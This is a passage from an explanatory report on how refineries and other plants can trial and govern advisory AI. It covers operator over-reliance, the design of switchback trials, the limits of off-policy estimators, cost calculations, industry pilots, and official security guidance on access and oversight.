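Skill loss is slower. An operator who always gets the diagnosis from the AI stops practising diagnosis, and may be unable to do it when the AI is wrong or out of service. Suppose the heater has ten real faults a year, shared among five crews, or two per crew. If the AI correctly diagnoses 90% of them, each crew has to diagnose a fault unaided about once in five years, which is too rarely for most people to stay good at a difficult task.

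A two-hour experiment cannot detect whether relying on the AI erodes operators' skills. A fair test would measure operators' unaided performance before the AI is introduced and after many months of use, and compare them with crews who never had it, since skills at rare tasks fade anyway. A well-designed AI could also improve these skills, as Abbas and colleagues hope, if new operators learn from its shortened procedures which steps matter. The test would have to establish whether they learn the steps or only learn to read them off the screen.

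### Remedies for over-reliance

The CISC researchers also observed some under-reliance. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI, and that some turned to it only when they ran out of time. Others tried to follow both at once, thought that the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Several didn't notice its suggestions straight away, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. An experiment has to include both kinds of advice to show whether a remedy helps operators accept the good and reject the bad.

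Explanations are the most popular remedy. The CISC software named the fault and its possible consequences, and participants who found it easier to understand had better awareness scores, but no group saw the same advice without an explanation. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a "what if" display that forecasts the result of each option. This seems more useful than a justification because the operator can later check the forecast against what the plant does. If the AI predicts that carbon monoxide will stay flat at 2.1% oxygen but it rises, something is wrong. An explanation that only restates the evidence is much weaker, because in a case like the leaking casing it would be clear and persuasive but false.

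Language models make this worse in one respect, because they can fluently justify almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. But they also help, because an operator can ask a language model what evidence would show that its advice is wrong, a question the formaldehyde software couldn't answer. The CISC results don't show which effect would be stronger.

Displayed confidence helps only if it is accurate. Of 100 recommendations that an AI marks as 90% certain, about 90 should be right. Even then, the number reflects only the faults that the model takes into account. If the model doesn't include casing leaks, the AI will display the same confidence with a leak as without one. Displayed confidence can warn operators about sparse data or unusual conditions, but it offers little protection against a false reading that looks normal.

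The CISC display showed participants a range when the two programs disagreed and an exact value when they agreed. Participants who said that the exact values increased their trust also tended to react faster. But people may overestimate how certain an exact value is. The figure of 5.6 cubic metres an hour looks more certain than "between 4 and 7", although the plant might do equally well at 5. For the heater, recommending "between 2 and 2.5%" might convey the uncertainty better than recommending 2.1%.

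Amazu and colleagues recommend **asking for the operator's judgement first**. They would hide the AI's suggestion at the start and let operators ask for it if they can't resolve the problem themselves. They based the idea on watching participants and have not tested it. The rationale is good, because an operator who has already committed to an answer will notice when the AI's answer differs. At the heater, an operator with no advice on the screen would probably leave the oxygen at 3.0%, and would then need a reason to change it to the AI's 2.1%.

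In scenario 2, the AI's users reacted 204 seconds sooner, and hiding the advice for a few minutes would have used up that gain. Hiding the advice therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as saving fuel in the heater, but works badly for alarms. Mietkiewicz and colleagues make a similar distinction, favoring written procedures when there is time and the AI when there isn't. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because the AI helped least in the alarm flood, which was the most hurried scenario.

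A plant could at least keep the early warning and delay only the recommendation. The operator would learn at once that the nitrogen flow is low, form a view, and then see what the AI proposes.

Practicing without the AI is the most direct way to counter skill loss. Operators could run the heater without recommendations for one shift a week, and do simulator drills in which the AI gives no recommendation or a wrong one. The drills are probably more valuable, because an ordinary shift rarely includes a fault. They also let operators experience a convincing error, which a warning in a training manual can't replace. If each of 20 operators saw three different wrong recommendations a year in these drills, the plant would also have 60 observations of how often its own operators accept wrong advice.

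Requiring a click doesn't work as a remedy. Participants in the CISC experiment had to press a button to acknowledge each suggestion, and they frequently forgot. A click also doesn't prove that somebody has thought about the advice. The button did let researchers and participants see which suggestions were still open.

### From students to night shifts

The CISC participants had an hour's training on a plant they had never run, so they needed more help than an experienced operator would. Somebody who has worked with the same nitrogen system for ten years doesn't have to search for the procedure, so the AI would probably save them less time. An experienced operator also has a better chance of recognizing bad advice, for example by remembering that the heater's casing leaked last winter.

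Other differences could make real operators more complacent than the students were. The students had no history with the AI and no reason to trust it, while an operator might have followed it successfully for two years. The participants also knew that something was going to happen, and the fault in the first two scenarios came 60 seconds after the start. At four in the morning, after weeks without a real fault, an operator is tired and doesn't expect one. Complacency depends on these conditions, and a short daytime session with a fault in every scenario removes them. Real operators also work in crews, where a colleague may catch an error or assume that somebody else has checked.

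Some of these results are therefore more likely than others to hold in real plants. Early, specific advice is likely to speed up experienced crews' response to a simple fault, though by less than it did for students. The weak result in the alarm flood deserves attention from any plant, although professionals might cope better than the students did. The drop in situation awareness is a reason to measure awareness during drills, asking operators the same questions with and without the AI. The experiments provide no figure for how often operators accept wrong advice, which is the figure most needed for the heater's accident estimate. A plant would have to measure this with its own crews, including the night shift.

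## Trials on working plants and the measurement of value

A plant can find out whether an AI saves fuel and how its crews treat the advice only by testing the AI on its own equipment. A cautious trial on a heater, for example, would have four stages. The plant first measures how the heater runs without the AI, then runs the AI without showing anyone its advice, then shows the advice to a few operators, and finally switches the advice on and off at random.

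### The baseline period

During the baseline period, engineers record how much gas the heater burns per tonne of oil, along with anything that affects this figure, such as the temperatures of the incoming oil and air. They use these records to work out the normal fuel use and how much it varies from shift to shift.

The variation can hide the effect of a trial. Vizcarra and Napier-Munn write in *Experimental Design for Continuous Improvement and Optimisation* that this happens frequently in mineral processing, where the ore keeps changing. In an example from the same conference volume, *AI and Data-Driven Decision Making*, a copper plant could earn $11 million a year by recovering 2% more metal. But recovery at a typical plant ranges from 82% to 94%, so nobody would notice a gain of that size by looking at a chart.

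Weather alone can spoil a comparison of fuel use before and after the AI is installed. If the baseline covers the winter and the AI runs in summer, the air might enter the heater 20 °C warmer, which saves about 0.8% of the fuel. That is more than the 0.5% saved by lowering the heater's oxygen from 3.0% to 2.1%.

Engineers can correct for weather and other known influences with a regression model that includes a term for whether the AI was running. Napier-Munn (2008) reviews several such corrections in *Practical problems in running statistically valid plant trials, and their solution* and concludes that none is as good as a designed experiment.

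### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the AI runs on live data, and the software stores each recommendation where the operators can't see it. This exposes the AI to late readings, server restarts and other routine problems that it wouldn't meet in a replay of historical data.

Shadow operation is the best stage for testing warnings because operators cannot see them. An operator who sees a warning may act on it and prevent the alarm, and then nobody can tell whether the warning was correct. In shadow operation, engineers can count how many warnings were followed by a real fault and measure how long each fault took to appear. The plant should still let one engineer read the stored warnings and call the control room if one describes an immediate danger.

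This stage also shows how often operators do what the AI recommends without seeing the recommendation. The plant later needs this figure to work out how much of the saving is due to the AI.

Like a replay, shadow operation can't directly show the result of advice that nobody followed. If the operator leaves the heater at 3.0% oxygen when the AI recommends 2.1%, the historian records only the fuel use at 3.0%. The AI's forecast for 2.1% can't replace a measurement, because it comes from the model under test.

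The same limit applies to the "advisor mode" described in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), in which a controller only recommends settings, such as a higher water flow. Because there is no record of the process responding to these settings, the usual measures of control error don't apply.

### Estimating results from past decisions

Operators do sometimes choose the recommended setting on their own, and engineers can try to learn from those occasions. The standard method is the inverse-propensity estimator. In the form that appears in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), it is

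V = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / μ(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*

where

- V is the estimated average result of following the AI
- *n* is the number of recorded decisions
- *xᵢ* is the state of the plant at decision *i*
- *aᵢ* is the action the operator took
- *rᵢ* is the result, such as dollars saved
- π is the probability that the AI would recommend that action in that state
- μ is the probability that operators would choose it, called the propensity.

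Dividing by the propensity gives more weight to actions that operators rarely took. Suppose the records cover 1,000 hours, half with light oil and half with heavy oil. With light oil, operators ran the heater at 2.1% oxygen in 250 of the 500 hours and saved $2.00 an hour compared with running it at 3.0%. With heavy oil, they ran it at 2.1% in only 50 of the 500 hours and saved $0.50 an hour.

A plain average over those 300 hours gives $1.75 an hour, which is too high because most of them were light-oil hours. For an AI that always recommends 2.1%, the estimator weights each light-oil hour by 1/0.5 = 2 and each heavy-oil hour by 1/0.1 = 10. The hours at 3.0% get no weight, because the AI would never have recommended that setting. The result is

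(250 × 2 × $2.00 + 50 × 10 × $0.50) / 1,000 = $1.25 per hour

which is correct for a plant that uses the two oils equally.

**The estimator fails if operators never took the recommended action.** Suppose they never ran heavy oil at 2.1%. The records contain no such hours to weight, so the estimate is $1.00 an hour regardless of what would have happened. If the flame were unstable under those conditions and the plant lost $6 an hour in production, following the AI's advice would lose an average of $2 an hour. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the loss.

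*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes a partial solution to the problem for cases where people followed a fixed rule. If the plant's procedure required 3.0% oxygen above a certain gas flow and 2.1% below it, engineers could compare hours just above and just below that flow. They would still learn little about hours when the flow was far from that level.

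**The estimator also fails if operators acted on information that is missing from the records.** An operator may lower the oxygen only when the flame looks steady, and no instrument records how the flame looks. Suppose the flame is steady half the time, and running at 2.1% oxygen saves $2 an hour when it is steady but costs $3 an hour when it is not. The records include only the hours at 2.1% that saved $2, so the estimated saving is $2 an hour. Following an AI that always recommended 2.1% would lose an average of $0.50 an hour.

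Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even small hidden influences can heavily bias the estimate if they affect every decision in a sequence. They propose calculating a worst case instead of a single figure, a method that works better when the hidden influences affect only one decision. In a simulation in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), the estimator identified the better of two options only when past choices had been close to random.

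The same problem affects software that bases its advice on what operators have done. According to R&D World, Honeywell and Chevron planned an alarm-guidance program that searches past records for the actions that returned the process to normal. Such a program can learn that operators opened a valve after a certain alarm without learning what they saw or heard that led them to open it.

### Showing the advice to a few operators

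In the third stage, a few operators see the advice and decide whether to follow it. Plant staff learn how long each recommendation takes to handle, whether the display makes sense at 4 a.m., and why operators reject advice.

Some operators will reject good advice because it looks unfamiliar. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) warns that a program trained by trial and error may run equipment very differently from the rules operators know, which can make them less willing to accept it even if it performs well. It is better to discover this in a trial with four operators, before the whole plant starts using the program.

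This stage can't establish the AI's value, because the operators who volunteer are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and perhaps more skilled. If their shifts use less fuel, the plant can't tell whether the saving came from the AI or the operators.

### Switching the advice on and off

The fourth stage removes that ambiguity by randomizing when the advice appears. Researchers call this a switchback experiment. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) describes an older use of the method in dairy farming. Cows differ so much in milk yield that switching each cow between two diets gives a more precise result than keeping each on one diet. The trial likewise compares the heater with itself, so the plant doesn't need a second, identical heater.

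The switching has to be random because supervisors would otherwise tend to turn the advice on during calm shifts. Engineers then compare all shifts with advice against all shifts without it, whether or not operators followed the advice. Counting only the occasions when operators followed it would bias the comparison, as with the steady flame, because operators choose which advice to follow.

The number of shifts the trial needs depends on the size of the saving and the baseline variation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real saving at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is

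shifts in each group = 16 × (variation / saving)²

where the variation is the standard deviation of fuel use from shift to shift. Suppose this is 3% after corrections for the weather and the oil. If the AI could save 3% but operators follow 40% of its advice, the saving is 1.2%, and the plant needs 100 shifts in each group. With three shifts a day, the trial takes about 67 days.

If the AI can save only 0.5%, the saving at the same acceptance rate is 0.2%, and the plant would need 7,200 shifts, or more than six years, to measure it. A trial on a single heater can't usefully measure a saving that small, so any supplier who claims to have measured one should have data from many heaters or data with far less variation.

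A trial with a clear result may be able to end early. *AI and Data-Driven Decision Making* describes a method for paired trials, in which each test period has a matching comparison period. The method often cuts the length of a trial by about half without increasing the risk of a wrong conclusion. The plant has to set the stopping rule in advance. If engineers check the results every day and stop as soon as they look good, chance alone will eventually give them a "significant" saving.

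#### Shifts or weeks

Switching by week gives a much less precise estimate than switching by shift, though it sounds simpler. Shifts in the same week share the same oil, weather and equipment faults. If their fuel use has a correlation of 0.3, a week of 21 shifts provides only as much information as three independent shifts, so the trial would take about 67 weeks instead of 67 days.

A small number of weeks also limits how convincing the result can be. Suppose the plant picks four weeks out of eight at random for the advice. There are 70 ways to pick them, and if the AI has no effect, each is equally likely to show the largest saving. Luck alone would therefore produce the strongest possible result 1 time in 70. With three weeks out of six, it would do so 1 time in 20. Recording the fuel flow every second instead of every hour doesn't change these odds.

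The drawback of frequent switching is that effects carry over from one period to the next. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes this trade-off, in which shorter periods reduce random error but increase the bias from carryover. The heater has two kinds of carryover:

- **The set point stays where it is.** If an operator enters 2.1% during a shift with advice, the heater keeps saving fuel in the next shift, and the trial credits the saving to the shift without advice. Operators should return the heater to its normal setting at each change, and engineers can ignore the first hour while temperatures settle.
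- **Operators remember.** After a month of advice, they know that 2.1% usually works on light oil and may choose it without being told. If they keep half the benefit in shifts without advice, a true saving of 1.2% looks like 0.6%.

Discarding the first hour does not remove carryover from operators' memory. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops a test for carryover of limited length. The test uses only results whose recent history was entirely with or entirely without the treatment. But an operator's memory may last longer than the whole trial. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carryover, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems among the reasons not to use on-off designs.

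The plant can instead introduce the advice to one crew at a time, in random order, and never withdraw it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists this stepped-wedge design as an option for trials of algorithmic advice. The design suits trials in which operators learn over time, but a plant with five crews has only five starting dates to randomize, and crews will still share what they have learned when they talk at shift changes.

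Engineers also have to measure enough of the plant to tell whether savings in one place increase fuel use in another. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) shows that small trials of heating and cooling controls can greatly overestimate savings because heat flows in from neighbouring rooms. Similarly, if a plant heater run on the AI's advice delivers slightly cooler oil and the next heater makes up the difference, the second heater burns the fuel that the first appears to save. The trial should therefore count the fuel for both.

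### The heater's value in dollars

Suppose the refinery runs the AI on four heaters of this size, which together burn $10 million of gas a year. The supplier predicts a saving of 3%, and operators follow 40% of the advice. The plant saves

$10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = $120,000 per year

The AI makes 100 recommendations a day across the four heaters, and each takes an operator two minutes to read and decide on. At $60 an hour, this costs

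100 × 2 minutes × 365 days × $1 per minute = $73,000 per year

which leaves $47,000 before the plant pays for the software.

The first line assumes that the 40% of advice operators follow is worth 40% of the total. If they follow the small changes and reject the large ones, it is worth less. The plant should therefore weight each recommendation by its predicted saving. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) similarly measures, for a system that recommends transfers, the share of the total amount transferred that came from accepted recommendations. This share rose from about 24% before deployment to 74% afterwards, but the paper cautions that the share doesn't measure financial benefit.

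The larger question is how much of this advice operators would have carried out anyway. Suppose shadow operation showed that operators who couldn't see the advice still made changes worth 15% of the predicted saving. Only 25 of the 40 percentage points would then be due to the AI, and its saving would fall to $75,000, which barely covers the operators' time. A randomized trial subtracts these changes automatically, because operators also make them in shifts without advice.

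The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (hypothetical) | Net value per year |
|---|---|
| As calculated above | $47,000 |
| Operators would have made 15 of the 40 points anyway | $2,000 |
| Each recommendation gets a six-minute check | −$99,000 |
| The AI can save 0.5% of the fuel instead of 3% | −$53,000 |
| The AI makes 10 recommendations a day for the same saving | $113,000 |

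The third row is a concern because sending a colleague to look at the flame takes six minutes. The saving covers about 3.3 minutes of operator time per recommendation, so the AI is profitable only if operators usually skip that check. On a quiet shift their time costs nothing extra, since they are in the control room anyway, but this no longer holds if reading advice keeps them from noticing something else.

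The calculation also leaves out accidents. The estimate of 0.003 accidents a year was based on 1,000 recommendations for the heater, but 25 a day is about 9,000 a year. If the other rates stay the same, each heater would have about 0.027 accidents a year. At $5 million per accident, accidents at the four heaters would cost an average of about $550,000 a year, several times what the AI saves. This is probably too high, since many of the additional errors would repeat earlier ones. But the risk is a strong reason to have the AI recommend only changes worth making, which would also reduce the time spent reading recommendations.

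### What to record during a trial

The plant also needs to track the following measures, because fuel use alone doesn't show whether the AI is becoming more dangerous or less accurate. The figures are invented, for one heater.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | Right recommendations followed ÷ right recommendations shown | 394 of 980, or 40% |
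| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations shown | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Warning time | Minutes from the warning to the alarm, if nobody intervened | Half of warnings give over 8 minutes |
| False alarms per shift | Warnings with no fault behind them ÷ number of shifts | 88 in 1,095 shifts, or 0.08 |
| Overrides with reasons | Rejected recommendations, sorted by the operator's reason | 60 for "flame unsteady" |
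| Drift | Running total of measured minus predicted fuel use | The total keeps rising |

An overall acceptance rate can hide how often operators follow wrong advice. In the example, operators follow 400 of 1,000 recommendations, including 6 of the 20 wrong ones. If they followed 384 right and 16 wrong ones instead, overall acceptance would still be 40%, but they would have accepted 80% of the wrong advice, and the estimated accident rate would rise from 0.003 to 0.008.

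To split the rate, someone has to decide which recommendations were wrong. Misra and colleagues separate action from diagnosis, and that works here too. The engineer who judges the recommendations shouldn't know whether the operator followed them, since a bad result makes the advice look worse. Because wrong advice is rare, the plant has to review hundreds of recommendations or supplement the trial with simulator drills.

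An average warning time can also mislead. Five warnings of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 30 minutes average 12 minutes, but three of them are too short for a six-minute visit to the flame. The plant should report how many warnings leave enough time for the expected response.

Operators' reasons for overriding the AI's advice can supply information that the historian lacks. If operators often enter "flame unsteady", the plant has found an unrecorded factor in their decisions and could install a camera or flame sensor to record it. If they enter "already done", the savings shouldn't be credited to the AI. A short list of reasons with room for a comment is probably enough, because busy operators won't write long explanations.

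Drift can be too small to see on any one day. Suppose the heater starts to burn 0.2% more than the AI predicts, while the daily prediction has a random error of about 1%. In a running total of the daily differences, the drift adds up to 20 percentage points after 100 days, while the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 10. Napier-Munn recommends plotting this total, in what is known as a cusum chart, as a visual aid for spotting trends.

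The AI's advice can also cause drift. If operators follow it, the heater spends more time at 2.1% and less at 3.0%, so the data no longer resemble those the model was trained on. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations* (2019) makes this point about business processes, where acting on a prediction changes the conditions for the next one.

### Results from refineries and mineral plants

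Honeywell's pilots are the most prominent trials of AI warnings in refineries. In October 2024, the company announced that it was working with Chevron on AI that assists operators (Honeywell, 2024). A year later, it reported preliminary results from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas (Honeywell, 2025). On a delayed coking unit, which turns heavy residue into lighter products and solid coke, the software forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

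Honeywell (2026) later gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes for its pilots, which is lower than the 12 minutes. The 12 minutes came from five events on one unit, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse. In June 2026 Honeywell announced a larger product that includes the assistant, and SME Channels' *Honeywell unveils AI-powered Experion Cognition* quotes the same average.

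Honeywell's announcements don't include the number of false alarms or missed events, or a comparison with shifts that lacked the software. Honeywell says the warnings let operators take corrective action, but if an operator prevented an alarm, somebody had to estimate when it would have gone off. The pilots are reasonable evidence that the software can sometimes give early warning, but they don't show that it reduced downtime.

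Some larger claims are forecasts. In October 2026 Honeywell estimated that another AI product could bring more than $60 million a year in gross benefits at Dangote's refinery in Lekki, Nigeria. According to a footnote in Honeywell's announcement, the figure excludes implementation costs and isn't guaranteed. Like the 3% that the heater's supplier predicted, it was estimated before anyone measured how much of the advice operators follow.

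Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, tested AI-driven autonomous operation with Honeywell in a working plant. According to WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), the results indicate the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut downtime by 20%. The words "up to" and "potential" make these figures hard to interpret. The figures also concern a system that acts on its own, so they do not reflect the losses that occur when operators reject good advice.

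A better-documented result comes from an iron-ore mine in Brazil, where Costa, Vaz and colleagues (*Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System*, 2025) switched automatic control software on and off in a grinding circuit over 67 days. When nothing else limited production, throughput rose 5.5%, from 541 to 571 tonnes an hour, and energy use per tonne fell by more than 5%.

This is a real comparison in a working plant, but it isn't independent, because the researchers include employees of the mine and of Andritz, an equipment supplier. Costa and colleagues don't describe the switching as random. The software also changed the settings itself, so the same program would probably have achieved less as an adviser. If operators had made 40% of the changes it recommended, and each change had been equally valuable, the gain in throughput would have been about 2.2%.

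Plants have long used this kind of design, including for changes unrelated to AI. In 2007 the Raglan concentrator tested a new chemical for recovering metal from ore. *Design and measurement of small recovery gains* describes a three-month baseline followed by on-off switching, which the engineers chose because measurements taken close together resemble each other. They found small but statistically significant gains in the recovery of nickel, copper, platinum and palladium. A plant that can test a chemical this way can test an AI the same way, except that operators can remember the AI's earlier advice while it is switched off.

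*Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants* (2025) reports a system that combines machine-learning models with human judgement to find efficient settings for a coal-fired power plant. The recommended settings were verified in operation at the plant, which shows that they were achievable, but the value of the advice depends on how they compare with the settings the operators would have chosen in the same conditions.

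### Power grids as an easier case

Grid operators have an advantage over refineries because they can calculate fairly accurately what would have happened under a different decision. Electricity follows well-known equations, so if an operator rejects a recommendation, engineers can simulate it with the same supply and demand and calculate the load on each line.

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has an advisory tool called GridOptions. Substations can connect their lines in different ways, and changing the connections can divert power from an overloaded line. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations. Each evening, the tool spends about an hour searching the possible arrangements for the next day and narrows them to 20 to 30 strategies, from which the operator chooses.

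The tool balances the load on the lines, including the load if another component fails, against the amount of switching. Operators may prefer a slightly worse strategy that keeps the same arrangement all day. The choice is theirs partly because they may have information the software lacks, and such information undermines the inverse-propensity estimator.

Viebahn and colleagues compare the new strategies with those that operators already knew and report a significant improvement. The developers, several of whom work for TenneT, calculated the comparison from forecasts for the next day. This comparison is good evidence that better strategies exist, but it doesn't measure how often operators choose them or how much congestion the grid then avoids. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed that even simple strategies could reduce line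 congestion by 10 to 20%.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls GridOptions one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room, and notes that people keep full control. NESO, Britain's national system operator, has studied similar tools. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* estimates that using two or three topology changes at once could save a further 1 to 3%, or about £75 million a year. This saving is still a prediction, because NESO found that existing products remained confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

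### Surveys of use

Surveys show how many plants use AI but little about whether it works. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, found in 2026 that 37% of organizations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimization or process control (Help Net Security, *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, 2026). Of the systems in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection.

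For another 26% of operational deployments, respondents weren't sure whether their system had write access. So at most 48% can be confidently described as lacking it. SANS attributes the uncertainty to the number of companies involved. The AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply a part, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

Similarly, only 11.9% of respondents to a survey for Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell security products, had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation (Nozomi Networks, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*, 2026). The survey was about AI for cybersecurity, so it can't show how many plants use AI to advise on the process.

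In Finland, the IT supplier Advania surveyed the market for industrial network management. Companies use AI to monitor networks, find problems and plan changes, but want people to make the decisions, according to the trade publication ETN. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, knows of no Finnish industrial network where AI makes changes without human approval. ETN gives no sample size or percentages, and the survey concerns network settings rather than process settings such as a heater's oxygen level.

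Lindfors also describes customers who read the AI's explanation of a proposed change and then either make the change themselves (advisory-only) or let the AI make it (approve-to-execute). A survey that recorded only whether a human makes the decision would count the two arrangements as the same.

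## What official guidance, standards and law say

Government agencies and lawmakers have begun to set out what AI may do in an industrial plant. Their documents record what agencies and committees consider prudent, but don't show whether plants that follow the advice have fewer accidents, as a trial could. Their judgement still has some value because a security agency hears about attacks on many plants, and a single plant may never have noticed one.

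### The December 2025 guidance

The most detailed document is the guidance that CISA and its eight partners, from seven countries in all, published on 3 December 2025. BP and several security vendors, including Darktrace and Fortinet, contributed. Compliance is voluntary, and the guidance leaves existing legal duties unchanged.

The agencies want plants to ask first whether they need AI or whether an established technique would do. For the heater, a carbon monoxide sensor and a fixed rule for trimming the air might save much of the fuel that AI would.

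If a plant does go ahead with AI, the guidance favors pushing data out to it without giving it persistent access to the plant network. A brokered copy of the data or a data diode would meet that preference, but a read-only account on the plant's own historian would not, because it needs a live inbound connection.

The agencies also advise plants to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They worry that problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice doesn't forbid such control, and the agencies don't say how many set points an AI might control or how far it might move them.

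An approve-to-execute system follows the recommendation on human approval, since a person approves each change, but its standing connection into the plant conflicts with the recommendation on inbound access. A supplier could truthfully cite the guidance to support the approve button and leave out the part about inbound access.

The agencies' firmest statement is that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI can fabricate plausible answers. It would be safer to read this as a reason to keep language models out of the alarm response altogether, since the agencies also warn that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe operating conditions. Under a literal reading, a plant could comply even if a language model's answer led the heater's operator to ignore a carbon monoxide alarm, because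 the operator would still formally make the decision.

Plants should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's performance drops too low. The agencies leave the numbers to the plant. Suppose the refinery has an engineer review every recommendation for the heater, and withdraws the AI if more than 10 of the last 200 were wrong. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would exceed this limit by chance in well under 1% of sets of 200, while one that is wrong 10% of the time would exceed it in about 99%.

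The rule is reliable but slow. At 1,000 recommendations a year, an AI whose error rate suddenly rose from 2% to 10% would typically run for about a month before crossing the limit. The plant therefore also needs triggers that work within minutes, such as a stale time stamp or a disagreement between the oxygen sensor and the flow meters.

Withdrawing the AI doesn't undo changes the operator made on its advice, so the procedure for reverting must include a step for the operator to restore the heater's normal 3.0% oxygen.

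Some of the other recommendations concern suppliers. Plants should ask them for control over when AI features are on or off, and suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The second duty matters for advisory AI because a model that misreads casing leaks at one refinery will probably misread them at others that use it.

The agencies encourage plants to request explanations of an AI's output, but say it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT. They also say that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

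They do list three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, which cover security for AI models and the data supplied to them. A supplier that follows these may have a system that is hard to tamper with, but a model that no one has tampered with can still recommend too little air.

### The generator example

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional plant that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. The plant has to define the problem, the people affected and the measures of success before anyone recommends the AI.

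| Part of the assessment | What the fictional plant writes down |
|---|---|
| Problem | Generator failures cause high downtime and maintenance costs |
| Data needed | Past sensor readings and maintenance records |
| Main risk | Replacing equipment too early |
| Safety and security | Protected data, logged access, a ceiling on network load, and rare false alarms that give context |
| Success | Downtime down 25%, maintenance costs down 15%, overall equipment effectiveness up 10% |

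Overall equipment effectiveness is normally the product of three fractions: the share of planned time that a machine runs, its speed compared with its rated speed, and the share of its output that is good. A reader can therefore check whether the targets are consistent with each other.

If the generator is out of service 10% of the time, cutting downtime by a quarter raises its availability from 90% to 92.5%, a relative improvement of 2.8%. If speed and quality don't change, the same cut would raise effectiveness by 10% only if the generator had been out of service about 29% of the time. The targets are therefore a template, and a plant that copied them could reject a good forecasting system for missing a target that forecasting alone can't reach.

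The example's larger gap is that its success measures don't include how many failures the AI misses. The only risk it states is early replacement. Downtime captures some missed failures, but only after they happen, and serious failures may be too rare for a year's downtime to show a problem. The example also needs to give a number for "rare" false alarms. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives. That comparison showed that only about 9% of the heater's warnings were real.

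For a similar maintenance system with read-only data, the agencies suggest statistical checks for outlying predictions, a log of all inputs and outputs, and regular attempts by security testers to break the system. An outlier check would catch a forecast that jumps from 2 hours of downtime to 200, but not a model that has been slightly wrong every day since installation, so the plant still has to compare forecasts with actual outcomes.

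### Zero trust and the heater's permissions

In April 2026, five US departments and agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, a guide to applying "zero trust" in plants. Zero trust is a security approach in which being on the network is not enough to give a user or device access. Defenders assume that an intruder has already got in and try to limit how far they can go. The guide covers control systems in general, but several of its recommendations are directly relevant to an advisory AI.

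One option is to set read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller. The heater's AI could then read the oxygen level and the gas flow but not write to either. If the plant later chose approve-to-execute, it could allow writes only to the oxygen set point, and someone with a stolen account still couldn't control the gas valve.

Many older controllers can't enforce such permissions, and most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. For these systems, CISA and its partners recommend compensating controls around the device, such as a restricted network segment.

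They are also sceptical of remote access that is intended to be "read-only" but isn't technically restricted. Plants often intend such access only for monitoring, but can't enforce this without privileged access management, which controls and records who may make changes. A supplier that monitors its AI's performance from another country needs the same controls, even if its staff have promised not to change anything.

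The guide also warns plants that rely on isolation that air gaps, meaning the absence of any connection, can be bridged and that firewall rules can be too permissive. The agencies advise against buying equipment that depends on isolation alone for its security. A plant with a data diode still has reason to turn on its controllers' write protection.

Each part of the network should also be able to keep its critical functions running without outside help. This is easy with an advisory AI if operators have kept their skills, because the heater's controllers keep working when the AI is disconnected. During a cyberattack, security staff can disconnect an advisory AI on the business network within seconds, but they have to consult the operators before disconnecting a control system, because doing so can stop production or create a hazard.

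#### How many changes need a formal review

The December guidance suggests putting passive AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. The zero trust guide describes such a process for changes to OT systems. Engineers check whether the change is feasible, and others review its effects on safety, the physical limits of the equipment, operations and maintenance. A manager then authorizes it, and staff back up the system before and after the change.

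Nobody could carry out the five reviews 1,000 times a year for one heater's oxygen set point. Even at an hour each, they would take 5,000 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees, to save about 0.5% of the fuel.

A workable reading is that a review board formally reviews the limits and the operator makes routine changes within them. For example, the board might approve an oxygen range of 2% to 5% and a list of checks to make before going below 3%. Installing the AI, retraining its model, adding a data source or widening the range would each need a new review.

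Retraining is the easiest of these to overlook because the screen and the wiring look the same afterwards. But the retrained model may give different advice in the same conditions, so tests of the old version no longer show how it behaves.

### Agents that exceed their task

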